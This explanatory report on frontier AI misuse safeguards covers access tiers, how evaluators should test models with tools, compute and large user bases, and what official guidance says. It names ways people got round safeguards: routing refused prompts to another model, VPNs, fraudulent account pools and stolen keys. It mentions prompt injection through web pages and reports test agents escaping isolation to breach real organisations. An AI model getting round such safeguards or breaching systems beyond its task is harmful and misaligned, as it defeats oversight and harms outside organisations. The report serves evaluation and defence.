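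Two biological cases show what can happen when a safeguard blocks someone. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and doesn't claim that they intended harm. One was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help to predict a pandemic but also to cause one. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such requests, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were much less capable. Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited, mostly clerical help. The classifiers therefore seem to have reduced how much help the researcher got from Claude, although the company can't know whether the researcher also used a rival's model.

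The other case shows such a switch. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The safeguard kept Claude from helping with some of the work, but the work may have continued without it.

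Country restrictions have worked poorly against organised users. The influence campaigners in OpenAI's June report got round its ban on users in China with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Anthropic says that Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool after a ban. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba competes with Anthropic, so outside confirmation would help, but other cases in the report involved the same kinds of resellers and false identities. Country restrictions may still deter people with less money or patience, who would not appear in a report on those who got through.

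### One model with different safeguards

In 2026 developers began to separate access to a model from access to its most dangerous functions. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected, mainly for defensive security work, rather than letting anyone sign up and looking for misuse afterward.

Anthropic offered its next-generation model in two forms. Fable 5.1 has strong safeguards and gives general customers access to the model's general abilities. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is not open to the public, but approved organisations can use it to access the restricted abilities as well. The earlier Fable 5 already blocked a wide range of biological research questions, including many that legitimate scientists ask.

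OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-6 Astra in September, but mainly for cybersecurity. According to its announcement, the rollout began with a limited set of organisations and then extended to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards to more users through a programme called Daybreak.

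| Model | General users | Selected users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No access | Organisations that Anthropic chose |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable, with strong safeguards | Mythos, with fewer restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests | Full cyber functions for a small group of testers |

Attackers have already tried to get into such programmes. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model. The criminal broke into an AI services supplier, stole its keys for several AI providers, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. More than a dozen attempts to reach the model failed. Anthropic also did not see the Chinese companies that were copying its public models try to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Its report ends in August, before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out, so it covers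 neither model.

Selecting users works only if the checks address the right danger. Confirming that someone is a virologist doesn't establish what their employer will do with the results, so an honest researcher could pass every personal check and still contribute to a weapon. In the chikungunya case, the application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic compares this risk with the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, in which many scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

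For biology, Anthropic recommends checking both the account and the institution behind it, and keeping records of use. Record-keeping matters because some customers have agreements under which a service stores none of their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to conceal what its users were asking. A developer that gives more dangerous functions to people whose activity it can't review relies entirely on its initial check.

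### The case for wide access

Many more people defend computer systems than attack them, and the defenders need good tools too. Google uses its Big Sleep agent to find flaws in software and its CodeMender agent to repair them. Both examples show that AI can help defenders. But Google built these agents for itself, so the examples don't show that everyone needs access to the strongest models.

A better argument starts from Anthropic's point that cheaper attacks make it profitable to target organisations that criminals would once have ignored. A small clinic or charity is unlikely to get a place in a selective programme, but it may now face attackers with capable agents. If only large companies can use the best defensive models, criminals will have a reason to concentrate on smaller organisations.

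Wide access also lets developers learn about misuse while it is still fairly mild. Anthropic often sees influence campaigns while they are still being planned, before social media companies can see any posts. It has used what it learned to improve its safeguards and has shared information with other companies and governments. If a developer excludes these users, they may do the same work with a model that nobody monitors, where no one can learn from what they do.

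But a developer may detect misuse too late to prevent harm. The French-speaking hacker operated for a month and stole at least 12 gigabytes of data. The dating-app studio reached thousands of people before Anthropic cut off its access. Early cases of harms like these can still help to prevent later ones, but this is not true of an engineered epidemic.

### The case for narrow access

A few capable people can do much of the harm. The espionage groups in Anthropic's reports targeted dozens of important organisations, and one political hacker broke into at least 14. If a stronger model would help a few people like these much more than the public models do, denying them access to it could prevent more harm than banning thousands of unskilled users. The benefit depends on whether another developer offers them an equally capable model.

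Providers also find it hard to control who uses an account. Attackers who steal an API key (the code that lets a customer's software use a model) can resell it or use it for attacks that are billed to the owner and appear to come from the owner. The French-speaking hacker ran the whole campaign on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys during one intrusion and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google has seen attackers automate account creation so that they can keep using free trials and replace banned accounts.

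Every additional customer is another place from which someone can steal a key. If one customer in a thousand had a key stolen each year, a service with a million customers would lose about 1,000 keys a year, while a programme with 200 approved organisations would lose one every five years on average. The attacks on AI suppliers suggest that thieves would try harder to steal from the smaller group because its keys are more valuable. But a developer can require 200 organisations to use stronger security and can investigate unusual activity in each account much more thoroughly than it could with a million customers.

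The evidence favours limiting particular functions over limiting whole models. Most customers don't need an agent that can break into a network, and a developer can withhold that ability while still selling them one that writes software. Separating harmful functions from useful ones is harder in biology, where the same request can serve a treatment or a weapon. In about an hour, one user working through a reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. Anthropic's classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. A better classifier might not have helped, since the same findings could help someone make a virus stronger.

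## How evaluators should account for affordances

A test result describes how a model performs with a particular set of tools, computing budget and safeguards. An attacker may use the model under different conditions, and there may be one attacker or thousands. Official guidance from the United States, the European Union and Britain tells developers to consider most of these differences but largely leaves them to work out how.

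### What official guidance asks for

NIST advises evaluators to get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, fine-tuning it, or other means. For each threat profile, they should consider how many malicious actors may exist, what motivates them, and what they are able and willing to do. Before a release, they should also consider whether it would change how many people can access the model or what level of access they have.

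The guidelines include a way to find out how much the level of access matters. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to misuse the model with each kind of access a real attacker might have, from a limited online service to the code and weights. The evaluators then identify the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the team needs the weights, keeping them private is an important protection. If it succeeds through the public service, the developer has to strengthen the service's safeguards or give fewer people access.

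According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft added an appendix on measuring misuse risk. The appendix notes that testing a model with tools may better indicate its performance under realistic conditions, and it suggests giving the model the same biology software that a human would use for the job.

The voluntary guidelines are apparently still a draft. NIST took comments on the second version until March 15, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a page that tracks their progress, lists no final version.

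The European Union's rules have more legal force. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

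Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't include Meta, or DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind several leading open-weight models. Most of the developers whose releases are hardest to withdraw have therefore not signed the Code.

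The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lists sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. They include the model's access to tools and computing power, how the company releases it, how easily someone could remove its guardrails, how many businesses and individuals use it, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. The Code groups all of these under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources" without specifying which are affordances. Signatories have to consider a model's user base whether or not it counts as one.

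The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Evaluators must match the abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios, and they must match the tools and scaffolding of the products they expect the model to be used in. If a company plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, testing it only as a chatbot isn't enough, even if the attackers in its scenarios are amateurs.

The Code is weaker on how these facts should affect a decision. Signatories sort models into risk tiers, which they must define by capability and may also define by estimated risk. A company could therefore keep a model in the same tier when its users increase from ten thousand to twenty million. It would still have to consider the increase when deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable, but the Code gives no formula for doing so.

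Tools and user numbers can affect whether the law treats a model as having systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider the tools a model has access to, its registered end-users and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union can use it. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria, so no single one automatically decides the classification. But the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

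The figure of 10,000 business users is a reasonable sign that a model deserves attention, but user totals are a poor measure of misuse risk, since 10,000 accountancy firms might include no attackers.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) proposed that developers could carry out a new risk assessment after fine-tuning a model or substantially changing it in another way, such as by adding tools or plug-ins. The paper presented this as one of many emerging ideas rather than as government policy.

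### A procedure for evaluators

These texts can be combined into a procedure:

1. For each threat profile, list the affordances that the attacker will have at release and those the attacker could plausibly add.
2. Test the model with different combinations of tools, computing budget and safeguards.
3. Include a version with as few safeguards as possible.
4. Add a margin for measurement error and later enhancement.
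5. State how many people will have access and what share of them are likely to attempt the harm.
6. Name the changes that would make the results out of date.

The developer's product plan covers only some of the affordances evaluators should consider, because attackers bring their own software. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse profiles three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It suggests asking whether each could build tools for the model, fine-tune it on private data or get round its safeguards. The organised group might do all three, while the attackers with little expertise will probably use whatever the product includes and anything other people have made easy to download.

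Evaluators can set a much clearer target for elicitation by specifying an attacker's resources than by assuming "a well-resourced attacker". In a part that deals with stolen weights, the Code (Samwald et al.) describes an attacker equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The description is meant to set a standard for computer security, but evaluators could also use it for misuse.

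Evaluators need results with and without safeguards to estimate separately how often attackers get past the safeguards and how often those who do then succeed. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long runs and repeat runs. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, much longer than Moonshot's planned eleven-day gap for Kimi K3.

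The margin has to cover several kinds of error. NIST calls it a margin of safety and recommends a larger one when a risk is more severe or less certain. The Code requires signatories to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The UK government suggests acting at a lower "buffer" threshold, so that a developer has protections in place before the model reaches the level of most concern. None of them specifies how large the margin should be.

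Evaluators can calculate the part of their safety margin that accounts for chance. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To rule out a rate above 2%, evaluators would need about 149 attempts without a success. Many published tests of long attacks use ten attempts or fewer, so the margin for chance alone should be large.

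Evaluators have to use judgement to set the part of the margin that covers later enhancement. Gains from tools and scaffolding range from almost nothing to very large, so the best guide is how much users have improved a similar model on a similar task. The margin should also depend on how long the evaluation result must remain valid. The Code generally requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, and the developer of a hosted model can restrict it if the estimate proves too low. An open-weight release, however, needs a margin that covers every later improvement in scaffolding.

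NIST and the Code both tell evaluators to consider how many attackers there are, but neither gives a method. The most useful practice is to publish the assumed number as a range, with the reasons for it.

If evaluators state in advance which changes would invalidate their results, those changes are harder to ignore later. The Code similarly requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that a model is acceptably safe would no longer hold.

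### A browser and a public launch

In this invented example, a developer has checked the identities and employers of its 10,000 customers and offers them a model without a browser. It plans to add a browser that can fill in forms and open the service to 20 million people. One of its threat profiles describes a small criminal group that breaks into small companies and demands ransoms. The group has a few thousand dollars and some ready-made attack software but can't retrain a model.

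The evaluators list the browser, the group's own software, long runs and repeated attempts. They leave out fine-tuning because the developer doesn't offer it. They also notice that the browser may weaken the safeguards, because a filter that checks only what users type would miss instructions a user had put on a web page for the model to read.

The evaluators build a simulated company network and run 200 attempts in each setting with the safeguards off. With the best combination of software and budget, the model succeeds four times without the browser (2%) and 12 times with it (6%). The group would succeed 1% of the time using what it already has. A red team then attacks the public version, and from the results the evaluators expect 20% of attackers to get past the safeguards without the browser and 30% with it.

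For the vetted customers, the evaluators assume that one in a million is malicious, or 0.01 attackers on average. For the public, they assume one in 100,000, or 200 attackers, who each make one attempt a year. Leaving the damage per attack out of the formula for marginal harm then gives the number of extra successful attacks.

The cautious estimate in the last column of the table adds a margin to the observed success rate. Twelve successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%, and four successes with a rate as high as about 5%. The evaluators then multiply both rates by 1.5 to allow for better scaffolding over the next six months, which gives 15% and 7.5%.

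| Deployment | Attackers | Get past safeguards | Then succeed | Extra successes a year | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers, no browser | 0.01 | 20% | 2% | 0.00002 | 0.00013 |
| Vetted customers, browser | 0.01 | 30% | 6% | 0.00015 | 0.00042 |
| Public, no browser | 200 | 20% | 2% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Public, browser | 200 | 30% | 6% | 3 | 8.4 |

The browser multiplies the risk by 7.5, and the public launch multiplies it by 20,000. The developer could give the browser to its vetted customers now with very little added risk from this kind of attacker. To give everyone the browser without exceeding the 0.4 extra successes expected from a public launch without it, the team that builds the filters would have to cut the share of attackers who get past the safeguards from 30% to 4%.

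The share of malicious users is the least certain number. If it were between one in a million and one in 10,000, the public would include 20 to 2,000 attackers, and the launch with a browser would add 0.3 to 30 successes a year. This range is much wider than the difference between the ordinary and cautious estimates, and more testing of the model can't narrow this range.

A trial launch might help a little. Suppose the developer first admits 200,000 members of the public, and one user in 100,000 is an attacker. The trial would then include two attackers on average, and a developer that detects half of all attackers would have a 37% chance of detecting none. A trial that detects no attackers is therefore weak evidence that few users are malicious. Trials are more useful for finding faults in the safeguards, because ordinary users will trigger the filters far more often than attackers do.

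The evaluators would have to repeat the exercise for other threat profiles, and the results could differ. If laboratory work is the main obstacle for an amateur who wants to grow a virus, giving the model a browser may add little risk. But one success could kill thousands of people, so evaluators would need to add a larger safety margin to a small measured effect than they would for ransomware.

Finally, they decide what would make them test again. Not every change requires a full set of new tests.

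| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The browser can log in to accounts or run code | Tests of capability and safeguards |
| The model can work for ten times as long | Tests of capability at the new limit |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Tests of capability and safeguards on fine-tuned versions |
| Someone publishes better attack software that works with the model | Tests of capability with that software |
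| Someone publishes a working jailbreak | Tests of safeguards |
| The user base doubles, or identity checks end | The estimate of the number of attackers |
| The developer plans to publish the weights | Everything, on the assumption that safeguards are gone |

### When developers test again

Under the Code, signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined their argument for the model's safety. Samwald and colleagues give further training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must complete a full new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which could include an increase in user access.

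Developers' policies have often relied on measures of training instead. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training computation for efficiency improvements, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

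A rule based on training compute would miss both changes in the example, because adding a browser or 20 million users takes no extra training. A rule based on the calendar would eventually catch the browser, but perhaps months after the public had it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to what the example requires. It also covers significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as a major new feature, the option to fine-tune it or the release of its weights. The browser would probably qualify. It's less clear whether a larger user base would qualify if the product stayed the same.

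Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 kept formal risk assessment, organised around documents called Risk Reports, but Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This matters for retesting because a new test protects the public only if a bad result can change what the developer does. Anthropic has separately signed the Code, which commits companies to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

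Published evidence about how well companies carry out such tests is patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers with the Code's standard for elicitation. Its examples of good practice include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These measures deal with computing budget and don't show whether a company retests when it adds a tool or opens a service to more people.

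### The danger of realistic tools

The more closely a test resembles real use, the more harm it can do if something goes wrong. For example, an agent may need a live internet connection to show what an attacker could achieve, but the same connection lets it reach computers outside the test.

In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to METR's August investigation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. The evaluators had not meant to attack anyone, but the models had an affordance that the evaluators either hadn't intended or hadn't controlled.

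Evaluators should keep testing with tools, because tests without them would underestimate the risk. They can give an agent copies of real services on an isolated network, or saved web pages in place of the live web. The methods in NIST's appendix include simulated environments, safe substitutes for harmful tasks, and attempts to break into a real computer system, which the owner must agree to in advance.

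These substitutes lose some realism. A copied website may lack a fault that an attacker would exploit, and evaluators can't use saved pages to test how well an agent would use newly published information. Evaluators could limit this loss by letting the agent read the live web through a connection that blocks it from sending data or logging in, then having it carry out its plan on a copy of the target. If a final test needs to act on outside systems, a person should approve each action that could change them.

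The model version with the fewest safeguards needs the most containment, because evaluators have removed its tendency to refuse and the network around it may be the only thing that stops a harmful action. Evaluators should test the containment before adding a capable model, since an agent in a cyber test looks for ways into computers and may find one that the testers missed. They also need logs of the agent's connections and a way to stop every copy at once.

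### Objections to this approach

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that testing a model can't establish whether it is safe. A persuasive email might be honest marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it, who receives it and where its link leads. The model that writes the email may have none of this information. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be located outside the model, for example in email filters that can check the link.

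They are right that no test score can show a model to be safe everywhere. In the example, the estimates differ across all four deployments of the same model. If safety isn't a property of the model, as they argue, a good result with 10,000 vetted customers is no evidence that the same model is safe for the public.

Developers should still test models for misuse. Only the developer of a closed model can easily test it without safeguards, and only the developer decides who gets which tools. Defences outside the model also vary in strength. Email companies can stop many fraudulent messages after someone has written them, but there may be no equivalent filter for someone who has learned how to make a virus. The case against relying on the developer's tests is strongest when another company builds a product on the model and connects tools that the developer never sees. The developer can then supply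 its test results, but the other company has to assess its own product.

Worst-case testing can also exaggerate the danger. Few criminals could retrain a model as skilfully as the company that built it. If evaluators assume the best tools, the largest budget, no safeguards and a high share of malicious users all at once, they may describe a situation that will almost never happen. As a result, a developer might withhold a useful tool from millions of people.

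In the example, such assumptions add up. Allowing for chance and better scaffolding raised the estimate for a public launch with a browser from 3 extra successes a year to 8.4. Putting the share of malicious users at the top of its range as well would raise it to 84. Evaluators should therefore publish both a central estimate and a cautious one, and say which assumptions account for the difference. The central estimate is better for choosing between safeguards against common harms such as fraud. The cautious one deserves more weight when a single success would be catastrophic or when the developer can't reverse the decision.

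The Code also limits how extreme a test has to be, since companies only have to match the attackers in their own scenarios. A test for amateur criminals doesn't need OpenAI's training software, but a test before an open-weight release might, because states and rich companies will be able to use the model too.

The number of combinations is a more practical difficulty. Five tools that can each be on or off give 32 combinations. With three computing budgets and three levels of safeguards, there are 288 settings to test for each model on each task.

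Evaluators can avoid testing most combinations by starting with all the tools, the largest budget and no safeguards. If the model clearly fails even at a task easier than the real attack, weaker combinations are unlikely to succeed. If it does well, the evaluators can remove one tool at a time. With five tools, this takes five more tests, whereas testing every remaining combination would take 31. NIST similarly recommends starting with cheap tests and running more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

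This shortcut can mislead evaluators. A model with many tools may choose badly among them and do worse than it would with two. Two tools, such as a web browser and a database of scientific papers, may also do the same job, so performance drops only if evaluators remove both. Evaluators should therefore add a few tests of small sets of tools that an expert attacker would choose, and of any tools that overlap.

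The Code lets companies reuse the parts of a previous assessment that still apply, and it reduces the requirements for a model that is similar to one already judged acceptable. Samwald and colleagues don't allow this if a known difference in affordances could materially increase the risk. A developer that adds a browser to an otherwise unchanged model could keep its old results for the version without the browser but would need new results for the version with it.
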